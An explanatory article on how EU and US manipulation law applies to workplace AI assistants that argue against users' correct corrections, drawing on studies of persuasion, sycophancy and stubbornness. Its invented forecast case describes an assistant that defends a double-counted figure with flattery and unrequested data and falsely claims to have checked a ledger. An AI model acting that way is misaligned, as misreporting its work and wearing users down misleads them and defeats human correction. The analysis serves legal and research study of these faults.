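# How existing manipulation law applies to workplace AI assistants that argue against correction

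## The behaviour, the parties and the laws in question

A workplace AI assistant is a computer system that converses with people as part of their work. It drafts letters, summarises contracts, builds forecasts and answers questions about them. The employer usually buys it. Assistants make mistakes, and the usual safeguard is a person who reads the output and makes a correction, which means stating that something the assistant produced is wrong and should change.

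Some assistants argue when users correct them. Suppose an office manager asks how much notice her company must give to end a cleaning contract, and the assistant answers thirty days. She correctly points out that the contract says sixty. The assistant thanks her for reading so closely, explains that thirty days is normal for service contracts of this size, cites two other clauses and repeats its answer. She replies that she must have misread the page and accepts thirty days. The assistant has given her more arguments but no new information about the notice period. Walsh reports in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* that management consultants met the same pattern when they checked an assistant's work. This behaviour is roughly the reverse of sycophancy, the better-known tendency of assistants to agree with users who are wrong, though assistants may flatter users in both cases.

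A lawyer, a regulator, a software buyer or a works council (the body that represents employees to management in many European companies) may have to judge whether an episode like this broke a manipulation law. The answer depends heavily on who is involved and what they have signed.

### The parties and their contracts

The names for the two main parties come from the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online text, defines a provider as a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name or trademark. Many companies sell assistants that run on another company's language model, and the seller whose name is on the product is then the assistant's provider.

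A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain "authority" as responsibility for the decision to deploy the system and for how it is used. At work, the deployer is normally the employer. According to the same guidelines, employees who use the system following the employer's procedures and under its control are not deployers themselves. An employer that builds an assistant for its own staff is both provider and deployer.

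The loss may fall on someone who never saw the conversation, such as a client who paid for advice or an investor who relied on a forecast. According to Recital 13 in the AI Act's preamble (*Recital 13 Deployer*, ai-act-law.eu), the use of a system may affect people other than the deployer.

| Party | What it does | Usual contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Develops the assistant or sells it under its own name | With the employer: a subscription and terms of use |
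| Employer (deployer) | Buys the assistant and decides how staff use it | With the provider, with each employee, and with its own clients and suppliers |
| Employee (user) | Makes the correction and withdraws it | With the employer |
| Client or other third party | Relies on the result and may bear the loss | With the employer, or with none of the others |

Generally, only the parties to a contract can sue on it, although national laws make exceptions. The employee who gave way therefore has no obvious contractual claim against the provider, and neither does the client. A client who loses money will claim first against the employer, which must then try to recover what it can from the provider under terms the provider probably drafted. An employee who uses a private subscription for work, however, has her own contract with the provider.

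Contracts can divide the cost of a failure between provider and employer, but they do not decide whom the AI Act binds. For example, under the Commission's guidelines, the Act's separate ban on systems that infer employees' emotions applies to an employer who uses a system for this purpose, even if the provider's terms of use excluded it.

### What each law was made to stop

The European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (UCPD, 2005) prohibits practices that significantly impair a consumer's freedom of choice through harassment, coercion or undue influence. Undue influence here means exploiting a position of power to pressure the consumer. The prohibition covers, for example, a salesman who stays in a consumer's home after being told to leave. The directive applies to consumers' decisions about products, such as whether to buy, pay for or keep them, and leaves dealings between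 businesses to national law.

Contract law has an older doctrine, also called undue influence. In English law and the systems that follow it, a court can undo a contract or gift if one person unfairly persuaded another within a relationship of trust or domination, as when a carer talks a dependent patient into signing over a house. The UCPD does not affect this doctrine, because it does not change the rules on the validity of contracts. Its own rule on undue influence stops a trader's practice rather than releasing a particular victim from a bargain.

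Rules on deceptive interfaces came later, with online shopping and social media. A dark pattern is an interface design that steers people into choices they would not otherwise make. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026) gives the example of a false claim that a product is almost sold out. Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 bans such designs, but only on online platforms, which include marketplaces and social networks. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November 2026, would replace the UCPD, carry over its substance and add rules on dark patterns. Its Article 10 would cover every trader with an online interface, whatever the business model, as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) points out. The proposal would still cover only dealings between businesses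 and consumers, and it is not yet law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have yet to take positions. In the United States, the main federal rule is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce.

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act prohibits AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the underlying goal as keeping people able to make autonomous decisions. *Prohibited practices*, published by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, describes a concern with systems that reduce individuals to mere tools for achieving certain ends. The ban does not require a purchase or a consumer, so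 it is the most natural law to apply to an episode at work. However, it applies only if several conditions are all met.

### Directives, regulations, guidance and private claims

These laws differ in legal form, which affects what a person can do with them. A directive sets a goal that EU countries must reach through their own laws, generally within two years, according to the European Commission. A regulation is binding in its entirety across the EU, according to the European Union's *Types of legislation*. In guidance, a regulator explains how it interprets the law, but this does not bind the courts. A private claim is a case that a person or company brings in court on its own behalf, usually to get compensation or undo a contract.

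The UCPD is a directive, so a consumer in Spain or Poland relies on the Spanish or Polish statute that implements it. The Commission counts 27 such national regimes and wants the Digital Fairness Act to replace them with a single regulation, partly to reduce divergent interpretations. The AI Act is already a regulation. The EU amended it on 8 July 2026 through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Much of the commentary predates that change, so anyone applying the Act now should work from the amended text.

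The Commission's guidelines on the manipulation ban matter more than their non-binding status suggests, because there was little else to go on as of early 2026. The Act's bans had then applied for a year, and the Future of Privacy Forum found that no authority had announced any enforcement action under them. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, so a company that departs from the guidelines may turn out to be right, but it has no judgment to cite.

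Private claims and public enforcement also have different results. The UCPD does not rule out individual actions by injured people, and its consolidated text of September 2026 includes an article on redress. Under the AI Act, any affected person can complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, and the complaint may lead to an investigation and a fine. A fine does not compensate the person who complained, so anyone who wants money back still needs a legal basis for their own claim.

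### The forecast case

The following case is invented. Its facts are simple on purpose, so that each legal test can be applied to the same events.

A 40-person firm in an EU country subscribes to a workplace assistant on the provider's standard business terms. An analyst uses it through the firm's account to forecast next year's revenue. The assistant's forecast is €1.4 million. The analyst sees that a €200,000 contract appears twice, once under signed contracts and again under expected renewals. The correct total is €1.2 million, and she tells the assistant so.

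The assistant defends its figure three times. In its first reply, it adds a breakdown by quarter and a comparison with past growth, and says the two lines represent separate income. The analyst repeats her correction. The second reply praises her careful eye, says it is understandable that the lines seem to overlap, and leaves the total unchanged. When she objects again, the assistant says it has checked both lines against the firm's ledger and found no duplicate, though it has run no such check. The analyst writes that she must have misread the renewals line, withdraws the correction and sends the forecast on.

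The managing director sees only the finished document. Relying on it, he commits €150,000 to fitting out a second office, which he would not have done on a forecast of €1.2 million. The extra €200,000 in the forecast never arrives, and the firm abandons the office and recovers none of the money it committed. The forecast error is therefore €200,000, and the firm's loss is €150,000.

Several other facts matter to the legal tests. The builder and the landlord of the second office have no connection with the provider. The exchange did not concern the subscription, and the assistant did not urge the analyst to renew it, upgrade it or buy anything else. Nobody at the provider intended the assistant to defend wrong figures, but it is unclear whether the provider was aware that it tended to do so. The firm bears the loss. If the firm had been an accountancy practice preparing the forecast for a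 client, and the client had spent the money, the loss would have fallen on someone with no contract with the provider and no access to the conversation.

### The order of questions

Answering six questions in this order shows how the law applies to an episode. The fourth, about which statute applies, is hard to answer until it is clear who did what to whom, though lawyers are often tempted to start there because the statutes are the familiar part.

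1. **What happened?** The starting point is the sequence of messages: the error, the correction, each reply, and the point at which the user gave way. In the forecast case this includes the claim about the ledger and the fact that no check took place.

2. **Was it manipulation?** Persuasion works through reasons or open appeals that a person can weigh. Manipulation bypasses or impairs the ability to weigh them, and each law draws the line in its own way. A breakdown by quarter and a false report of a check may fall on different sides of it.

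3. **Whose decision did it affect?** The analyst decided to drop her correction. The managing director decided to spend the money, and he never exchanged a word with the assistant.

4. **Which law protects that person?** Much turns on whether he or she counts as a consumer, a business customer or an employee, and on whether the decision was of the kind the law covers.

5. **How bad was the harm?** A loss of €150,000 is serious for a firm of 40 people and trivial for a multinational. The AI Act's ban requires significant harm, whereas other rules look to the effect on a purchase or a contract.

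6. **Who can act?** It may be the firm, the analyst, a client or a public authority. The person with the strongest grievance is not always the one with a right to sue.

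## What assistants do when users correct them

The most direct evidence that assistants argue against corrections at work comes from *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, the working paper that Walsh reports. In it, Steven Randazzo and colleagues at Harvard, MIT and the University of Warwick analysed how consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) used GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in 2023. Researchers have since tested newer models, but mostly on slightly different questions, such as whether a model keeps its answer after an objection, or whether it can persuade a person to abandon theirs.

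### The consultant study

The consultants had to recommend one of a fictitious company's clothing brands for investment in a business case, and they could consult GPT-4 as they worked. The researchers logged all 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in GPT-4's replies.

The researchers studied what happened when consultants tried to validate the output, meaning to check whether it was right. Ferrazzi and Smith, in *AI doesn't just make mistakes. It defends them*, list three forms of validation: checking facts, exposing flaws and pushing back. Not all of these are corrections. A consultant who asks where a growth figure comes from has not yet said that it is wrong, and Walsh notes that many exchanges were requests for clarification or justification. *Is AI Persuasion Bombing You?*, a newsletter from Skills4Good AI, reports that GPT-4 escalated in all 132 validation attempts.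 That count is second-hand, and the company has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells AI training to lawyers.

According to Walsh, the replies escalated in three steps. GPT-4 first added statistics and other information to support its original recommendation. If the consultant pressed further, it apologised, flattered the consultant and gave assurances about its effort and transparency, but kept the recommendation. If the questions continued, it used a wider range of appeals at once. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* describes large volumes of data and analysis that the consultants had not requested, which could overwhelm users and lead them to override their own expert judgment.

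The researchers sorted the tactics into the three classical categories of rhetoric.

| Type of appeal | What GPT-4 did |
|---|---|
| Credibility (ethos) | Apologised for errors but treated them as minor; displayed its calculations; blamed the user for not supplying data |
| Logic (logos) | Added comparisons and precise-looking figures; reframed the analysis so that it still supported the first answer |
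| Emotion (pathos) | Repeated the user's own wording; told users they were right; wrote "we", as if the two were partners |

The three replies in the forecast case roughly follow these categories. The quarterly breakdown appeals to logic, the praise for the analyst's careful eye appeals to emotion, and the report of a check against the ledger appeals to credibility. Walsh describes assurances of effort, but the last reply goes further than anything in his account because it reports a check that never took place.

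It is less clear whether the replies changed anyone's decision. Randazzo told Walsh that users are "persuaded — or just simply beaten down enough — to accept the output". Walsh does not say how many consultants dropped a correct objection.

### How the 72 consultants relate to the 244

Accounts of the study disagree about its size. Walsh gives 72 consultants, as do Ferrazzi and Smith, while Stackpole (2026), writing for Harvard Business Review, gives 244. The larger number comes from a related paper on how consultants work with AI. In that study, which Walsh describes in *3 ways to use AI*, 244 BCG consultants, also using GPT-4, recommended one of three brands in a memo to the chief executive. The two papers share several authors.

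The 72 are probably the members of the 244 who tried to validate GPT-4's output. Walsh introduces them as consultants who attempted this, and the number of prompts supports that reading. The 4,339 prompts would average about 18 each across 244 people but 60 each across 72, which is a lot for a task with a one-hour limit. *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026) also reports nearly 5,000 interactions for the full group.

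If this reading is right, only about 30% of the consultants challenged GPT-4. If the count of 132 attempts is also right, those who did made slightly fewer than two each on average. The evidence for the later steps of the escalation would then come from a fairly small number of persistent users, far fewer than the figure of 4,339 prompts suggests.

The sister paper has more to say about decisions, because its authors scored each recommendation as correct or incorrect. They divided the consultants by working style:

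- "Cyborgs" (60%) worked with GPT-4 in a continuous back-and-forth and often challenged it.
- "Centaurs" (14%) used it for specific subtasks and kept control of the analysis.
- "Self-automators" (27%) handed over nearly the whole task. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI* adds that 44% of them accepted the output without changing anything.

Centaurs, the consultants who kept control of the analysis, were the most accurate. Candelon and colleagues write that cyborgs who asked GPT-4 to check its own work were sometimes persuaded by its confident defence of a wrong answer. This is the closest the research comes to showing that assistants change decisions at work when they argue against correction. It is weak evidence of cause because the consultants chose their own style, and the centaurs may have been better analysts to begin with.

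### Limits of the consultant study

The study's main weakness is that it had no control group. Some consultants could have used a version of GPT-4 that answered every challenge briefly and neutrally, and the researchers could then have compared how many in each group accepted a wrong recommendation. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much the rhetoric increased acceptance, because some users would have deferred to a one-line reply.

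It is also hard to know how much of the escalation was a fault. A user who asks for a justification is asking for more argument, so a longer reply with more figures may be reasonable. Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on learning technology, similarly argues that language models imitate how people respond when someone tells them to validate an answer. He also considers the model and the rhetorical categories dated. The model's age is the more serious problem for anyone judging an episode today, because developers have replaced GPT-4 several times. The study also covers only one task at one firm.

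Downes also doubts that the brand task has a correct answer. He writes that as a business student he might defend his own choice against a professor's. If the choice is a matter of judgment, GPT-4 was sometimes defending a debatable view rather than an error. This affects the accuracy scores more than the record of tactics, because an apology that concedes nothing is the same tactic whichever brand is best. The objection would not help the provider in the forecast case, where the assistant counted one contract twice.

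### Tests of how newer models respond to objections

*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test of 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and several small open models. Each model answered a question about one of seven subjects, including health, law and finance. A simulated user then objected, for example by calling the answer completely false, and the model replied. The researchers used another language model to label the 32,340 replies, recording what happened to the claim separately from how the reply treated the user.

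The models kept their original claim in 65% of replies, softened it in 18%, dropped it in 15% and replaced it with a different one in 1.5%. Yet 85% of replies validated the user through praise, apology or expressions of agreement. A third contained an explicit apology, and 59% of those kept the original claim, which is roughly one in five of all replies. Randazzo and colleagues saw the same combination of courtesy and resistance to correction in GPT-4, which is about three years older than these models.

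The test does not show how often models defend errors, because Alnasser and colleagues did not score whether the first answer was right. A good assistant should keep a correct answer when a user's objection is baseless. The simulated users also offered no evidence and objected only once, so the data cannot show escalation. The researchers' labels were least reliable on what happened to the claim, where two human annotators agreed with each other in 69% of cases.

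Replies differed widely between models and between tasks. GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim in 0.8% of replies and a small DeepSeek model in 40%. When the task was to give advice, the models often referred the user to someone else, such as a doctor or lawyer. They did this in 57% of replies on health and 49% on law, but in only 6% of replies about simple facts. An assistant is therefore more likely to refer an employee to a lawyer when she disputes a legal recommendation than when she disputes a date or a number.

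*Not One Belief* (2026) examines right and wrong answers separately. It finds that models abandoned correct answers after objections that gave no reason, but did not fix wrong answers after such objections or when asked the question again. By contrast, *Room to Reconsider* (2026) finds that even an uninformative objection can prompt a model to correct itself if it has enough room to reason before it answers. With a short reply limit, the same objection tends to produce sycophancy. Length limits and reasoning settings, which a provider or employer may control, could therefore affect how a model responds to correction.

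None of this shows how often such exchanges occur in offices. That depends partly on how often people notice errors and object to them, which simulated users predict poorly. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026), when the assistant endorsed a wrong position, the simulated user pushed back in 58% of cases and real users in 12%. Real users objected more often when the assistant disagreed with them, whether or not it was right. The analysis was exploratory and relied on a language model to judge correctness, but it suggests that many errors at work go uncorrected.

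### Experiments on persuasion in general

Other experiments test whether a model can change a person's mind when researchers instruct it to try. No one in these experiments corrects the assistant's work, but they are relevant because they measure whether the person gives in, which the consultant study leaves unclear.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Schoenegger et al., 2025), people took a quiz while a persuader, either a language model or a human with a financial incentive, tried to steer them towards a right or a wrong answer. The models were more persuasive than the humans. When the models argued for wrong answers, the quiz takers' accuracy fell. The effect weakened as people answered more questions, perhaps because they grew wary.

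*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) examined that possibility directly in four experiments. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions on subjects such as physics and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with an assistant, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. The researchers instructed some assistants to argue for the correct answer every time, some half the time and some never.

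Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation adjusted well. By the end, they followed the reliable assistant 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Participants who received no such feedback did not adjust. An assistant that had been wrong in every earlier conversation still persuaded them 48% of the time, and one that had always been right persuaded them no more often. Many employees are closer to the second group. The analyst in the forecast case, for example, would learn that the assistant was wrong only months later, when the revenue failed to arrive.

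Two further results bear on the consultant study. Conversations persuaded people far more than a bare statement of the assistant's answer did, so the argument itself has an effect. Randazzo and colleagues lacked this kind of comparison. Of all the strategies that Jones and colleagues examined, flattery was most strongly associated with success, although this does not prove that flattery persuaded people.

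These results probably overstate the danger to a specialist who is checking her own figures. The questions were so difficult that students in a trial run got 47% right, about what they would have got by guessing, and the participants in the first experiment were undergraduates who could not look anything up. When participants were already very confident of their answer, the assistant was more persuasive if it was arguing for the truth. An analyst who can see the same contract on two lines of a spreadsheet has better evidence for her view than a student guessing about probability. It is less clear how long she would hold that view if the assistant claimed to have checked the ledger.

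Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that their AI systems beat champion debaters at persuasion and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Moody points out in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* that participants gave the conversations an average of 14 minutes of sincere attention, which may be more than most people give an opposing view in daily life. This caveat matters less at work, because an employee who needs to finish a forecast may well spend 14 minutes arguing with an assistant about it.

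Earlier evidence was more mixed. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found too little evidence to say that models were more or less persuasive than humans overall, and results varied widely between settings. Differences in how interactive the exchanges were may explain some of that variation. Models have also improved since many of the underlying studies.

Persuasion of this kind can be reversed. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), researchers used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards to argue for conspiracy theories, and participants' belief in them rose. The researchers then told participants about the deception and had a second instance of the model rebut each false claim. Belief fell by 19 points, to below its starting level. The managing director in the forecast case received no such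 correction before he spent the money.

Benchmarks of manipulative conduct are of limited use for studying how assistants respond to corrections. DarkBench (2025) tests chatbots for six dark patterns, including sycophancy and attempts to keep the user talking, but not for defending a wrong answer against a correction. Whether a tactic in any of these studies works does not determine whether it amounts to manipulation.

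### Sycophancy, and how one model can show both faults

Researchers have studied the opposite fault, agreeing too readily, for longer. Alnasser and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Laban and colleagues in which models reversed their answers about 46% of the time when a user only asked whether they were sure, and accuracy fell by 17% on average. Ferrazzi and Smith describe a more recent study in the journal *Science*, in which Stanford researchers tested 11 models on requests for personal advice. The models endorsed users' actions substantially more often than humans did, and users often preferred the more agreeable models.

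*Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) defines a model as sycophantic if it adopts a user's wrong answer, and as stubborn if it keeps its first answer although information in front of it supports a different one. A model can be both, because the first definition concerns how it responds to pressure and the second how it responds to evidence. In the example of the cleaning contract, an assistant would be stubborn if it stuck to thirty days with the sixty-day clause on the screen. The same assistant would be sycophantic if it moved to ninety days because the manager insisted on ninety without pointing to any clause.

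In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) measured both resistance to correction and oversensitivity to it in Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview. They asked the models the same question twice and hid the first answer in some cases, which is impossible with a person who remembers answering. The models were more confident in an answer, and so less willing to change it, when they could see that they had already given it. But they also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them, compared with advice that agreed. The stronger tendency may vary from one exchange to the next, which would explain why two employees can have opposite experiences with the same product.

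Sycophancy can also make a model resist correction. *Flattery in Motion* (2025) tested models that answer questions about videos and scored how readily they accepted a correction after a mistake. The score was lowest, at about 4, when the model had explicitly endorsed a user's false statement, and was about 23 when the mistake followed a strongly worded false claim by the user. Video models differ from office assistants, but the pattern is worth looking for in a transcript. An assistant that agreed with an employee's mistaken assumption early in a conversation may later resist correction from that employee or a colleague.

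### Training pressures

The evidence on what causes sycophancy is fairly good. Developers commonly train assistants on human preferences. People compare possible replies, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they choose. If people tend to choose replies that agree with them, training rewards agreement. *Not One Belief* cites two studies that support this account. Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in several production assistants and traced it partly to human preference judgments. Perez and colleagues found that it increased with model size and with preference training. Such training is unlikely to be the only cause.

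The evidence for stubbornness is thinner. One likely cause is the effort to reduce sycophancy. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested 1,000 cases in which a model had answered wrongly and a simulated user tentatively suggested the correct answer. Models fine-tuned on examples of resisting users accepted only 27% to 47% of these corrections. Models trained with a method that rewarded better reasoning accepted 65% to 80% and still resisted sycophancy. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) similarly concludes that methods that stop models from yielding to unsupported objections can also stop them from learning from good ones.

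These experiments show that training against sycophancy can make a model stubborn, but not that it has done so in any particular commercial assistant, since providers' training methods differ and are mostly secret. Alnasser and colleagues offer limited, indirect evidence that developers' choices matter. The models' responses to objections did not correspond to how capable the models were, but they did differ by country of origin. Models from Chinese developers kept their claims in 76% of replies, and those from US developers in 58%. The comparison was exploratory and covered few developers.

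Hila Lifshitz, who co-wrote the consultant study, offers a commercial explanation. She told Walsh that the logic of systems like GPT-4 is "designed for adoption and stickiness", which would mean that the rhetoric serves to keep customers. It is plausible that preference training favours confident, friendly and detailed replies, and that the model keeps this style when its answer is wrong. But the consultants' transcripts don't show why OpenAI trained GPT-4 as it did. A better test would give the same corrections to one model before and after preference training and compare the replies.

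## Telling manipulation from honest argument

Some of what the analyst read in the forecast case was ordinary argument, and some may have been manipulation. Philosophers have proposed several ways to tell the two apart. Their definitions show which facts in a transcript matter, though they do not bind a court.

Most philosophers distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion and from coercion, which leaves a person no acceptable alternative. Defining it more exactly is difficult. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) explains that a definition limited to influence that bypasses reason altogether would cover little besides hypnosis and subliminal advertising as people imagine them, while one that covered every non-rational influence would include dressing well for a job interview.

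### Three accounts of manipulation

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decisions. In one example, friends put martinis in front of someone who should not drink. They tempt her openly, so the decision remains hers. In another, friends secretly plan to keep her from drinking and post articles about the calories in alcohol where they know she will look. These friends manipulate her, even though she agrees that the decision she makes is better.

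The victim may know that someone is influencing her without knowing how. Susser and colleagues describe a manager who gets her staff to work late by threatening to fire them, although she has no authority to do so. The staff can see the pressure but not that the threat is empty. Similarly, when the assistant reports that it checked the ledger, the analyst can see that it is defending its figure but not that it never checked the ledger.

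The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015), calls a statement manipulative if it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflective choice. He does not require the influence to be hidden, because he finds it too hard to say what must be hidden. Susser and colleagues reply that "sufficiently" brings in a value judgement. If it is right to trick a kidnapper to save the victim, the trick presumably engaged the kidnapper's reflection as much as it should have, so Sunstein's definition would not count it as manipulation. In *Manipulation* (2025), Sunstein says a manipulative act can be good and doubts that any single definition covers every case. Anyone who applies his test still has to decide how much reflection is enough, which is awkward in an office, where people routinely accept a colleague's figures without checking them.

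Robert Noggle, the philosopher who wrote the encyclopedia entry, starts from norms of good reasoning. Beliefs should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and emotions should suit the situation. In a 1996 paper he defined manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of such norms. This explains why invented facts and undeserved guilt are manipulative, but it does not obviously cover nagging or peer pressure, whose victims may believe nothing false. In 2025 he defined manipulation more broadly, as influence that works by inducing a mistake. Pressure then counts because it leads people to act against their better judgement, though philosophers have not settled whether it always does.

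### Open but overwhelming argument

These accounts disagree about an assistant that is open and accurate but relentless. Suppose the assistant in the forecast case had answered each of the analyst's objections with more growth rates, sector comparisons and quarterly tables, without flattering her or mentioning the ledger. Everything in them was accurate, but none of it concerned the duplicate contract, and eventually she gave up.

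Susser and colleagues would probably not call this manipulation if the analyst understood what was happening. They say the same of open guilt trips, because someone who knows about the influence can weigh it, and if she gives in when she could have resisted, she has acted on bad reasons. But they accept that people can be manipulated with true information when they don't notice the influence, for example through misleading framing. Their answer would therefore depend on whether the analyst noticed that the tables did not address her point.

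Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, rejects the requirement that manipulation be hidden. People who give up on cancelling a subscription because the website makes it tiresome often know what the company is doing. Klenk also objects that the requirement makes victims responsible for learning to spot manipulation. In a workplace, the requirement could mean that adding a warning label made an assistant's replies acceptable, even if their wording stayed the same.

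Under Sunstein's definition, both the amount of material and the time available to read it matter. An analyst can weigh ten pages of tables in a free afternoon, but she may have no real chance to reflect if she gets forty pages an hour before a deadline.

The replies could count as manipulative in two ways under Noggle's approach. The tables may draw the analyst's attention from the duplicate entry to less relevant matters. Or she may still believe that the contract appears twice but give up, against her better judgement, because she is tired. The second possibility fits Randazzo's remark that users of GPT-4 were sometimes simply beaten down.

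A good counterargument comes from the encyclopedia entry, which concludes that someone who keeps offering rational arguments after the listener has made clear that they are unwelcome is being excessive but does not seem manipulative. Yet the entry also lists continual nagging among tactics that one could reasonably call manipulation. A sensible way to tell persistent argument from nagging is to ask whether each reply adds a reason that bears on the dispute. If the assistant's tables showed that the two lines had different contract numbers, the analyst could hardly complain about their length. But it would be fair to suspect that the replies were persuading by volume if none of them mentioned the contract.

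### Sorting typical moves

A single reply can contain both honest and manipulative moves, so it is easier to classify each move than the whole exchange. According to the encyclopedia entry, the philosopher Anne Barnhill similarly recommends identifying the specific feature that prompts the charge of manipulation, then asking whether that kind of influence is a problem.

The table below applies the three accounts to seven moves, assuming the user's correction is right. Susser and colleagues, Sunstein, and Noggle did not write about assistants that resist correction, so some entries are debatable.

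| Move | Is the influence hidden? | Does it engage reflection too little? | Does it induce a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A relevant reason, such as a clause that bears on the dispute | No | No | Not if the assistant describes the clause accurately |
| An invented figure | Yes, the user cannot see that it has no source | Yes, there is no real evidence to weigh | Yes, a false belief |
| A flood of unrequested data | Only if the user does not notice that it fails to answer her | Yes, if she cannot weigh it in the time she has | Yes, if it distracts her or wears her down |
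| Flattery | Only if she takes it for a sincere assessment | Yes, if it replaces an answer | Yes, if unearned goodwill makes her less critical |
| An apology that changes nothing | Yes, if it suggests that the assistant has fixed the error | Yes, if it replaces an answer | Yes, if she stops checking |
| Blaming the user | Yes, if the assistant misstates what she did | Yes, if it diverts her from the error | Yes, if she comes to doubt a sound judgement |
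| False certainty | Yes, it conceals how weak the grounds are | Yes, it discourages checking | Yes, she becomes more confident than the evidence allows |

The invented figure is the clearest case of manipulation. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) holds that deception always bypasses a person's rational decision-making. Flattery is much harder to classify, since a polite sentence before a direct answer is harmless under all three accounts.

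Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) used a list of this kind in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, which tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In conversations about public policy, they counted eight manipulative cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning other groups, making people doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform and false urgency. The cues appeared in 30.3% of the model's replies when the researchers told it to use them, and in 8.8% when it had a covert goal but no such instruction. The lower figure doesn't measure ordinary office use, because the researchers had still asked the model to push people towards one side.

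This list would miss most of the moves in the table. It includes making users doubt their own perception, which is close to blaming the user, but it leaves out flattery, empty apologies and floods of data. Akbulut and colleagues also found that how often the model used the cues did not consistently predict whether people changed their minds. On public policy, for instance, the model was no more persuasive when the researchers told it to use them. A low score on such a test is therefore weak evidence that an assistant handles corrections honestly.

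### When the assistant is right and the user is wrong

Now suppose the analyst is mistaken. The two lines in the forecast are separate contracts with the same client, one already signed and one due for renewal, and €1.4 million is correct. The assistant sends the same three replies, word for word.

The first reply now helps the firm. In it, the assistant correctly explains that the two lines represent separate income, which answers the objection and stops the analyst from understating revenue by €200,000. An assistant that gave way here would be sycophantic. More generally, Klenk doubts that anyone could reliably identify manipulation from the wording alone. His example is the sentence "you promised to give it to me!", which can be part of a guilt trip or of an innocent conversation.

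The third reply is still a problem, because the analyst reaches the right total by relying on a check that never happened. Susser and colleagues accept that people can manipulate someone into a better decision, as the friends with the calorie articles did. The encyclopedia entry describes the philosopher Massimo Renzo's similar view that leading people to do the right thing for the wrong reason can be manipulation.

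Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm, which is interference with a person's reasoning, from outcome harm, which is the damage that follows. If an assistant defends a correct total by falsely reporting a check, it causes process harm but no outcome harm. The firm would have nothing to claim for, but the assistant would probably report a false check again when its total was wrong.

An assistant can also be wrong without manipulating anyone. In the original facts, €1.2 million is correct. If the firm's bookkeeper had entered the contract in the ledger twice, the assistant might say that the ledger shows two contracts and name both entries. Its answer would be wrong, but the analyst would know what it was based on and could look up the entries herself, so she would have a fair chance of catching the error.

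Anyone judging an exchange needs to know the right answer, what information the assistant had, and what it did before it replied. The conversation may not contain these facts. The assistant's information and actions also determine how much confidence was reasonable. An assistant that has just compared two contract numbers can say firmly that they differ, but one that is guessing should say so, even if the guess turns out to be right.

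### Whose intention counts

Many definitions of manipulation assume a manipulator with a purpose. Susser and colleagues require that someone intended to hide the influence, and Noggle's 1996 definition refers to an attempt. A language model may have no purpose that a court would recognise. Sunstein's account of lying raises the same difficulty, because a liar does not believe what he says. People with memory disorders who unknowingly fill gaps with falsehoods are therefore not lying, and an assistant that reports a check it never ran may be more like them than like a fraudster.

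*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests looking for intention in the system's designers, the product or service, the user, or the system's foreseeable effects, as in negligence law. In a workplace, the user is usually the person being influenced, so it makes more sense to look for intention in the employer's instructions than in the user's wishes.

Whether the provider is manipulating users depends on what it designed the assistant to achieve. Nobody at the provider in the forecast case wanted the assistant to defend wrong figures, but Klenk argues that manipulation does not require such a wish. He defines it as influence that aims at an effect through means that were not chosen to reveal reasons to the person. His example is software that tries several versions of a web page and automatically adopts the most successful one. If that version contains a dark pattern, the site's owner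 may have acted manipulatively through indifference, without meaning to trick anyone. Training on human preferences can resemble this if a provider rewards whatever replies people like and never examines why they like them. A provider that tests how its assistant responds to valid corrections, and retrains it when it does badly, is not indifferent, even if some bad replies remain.

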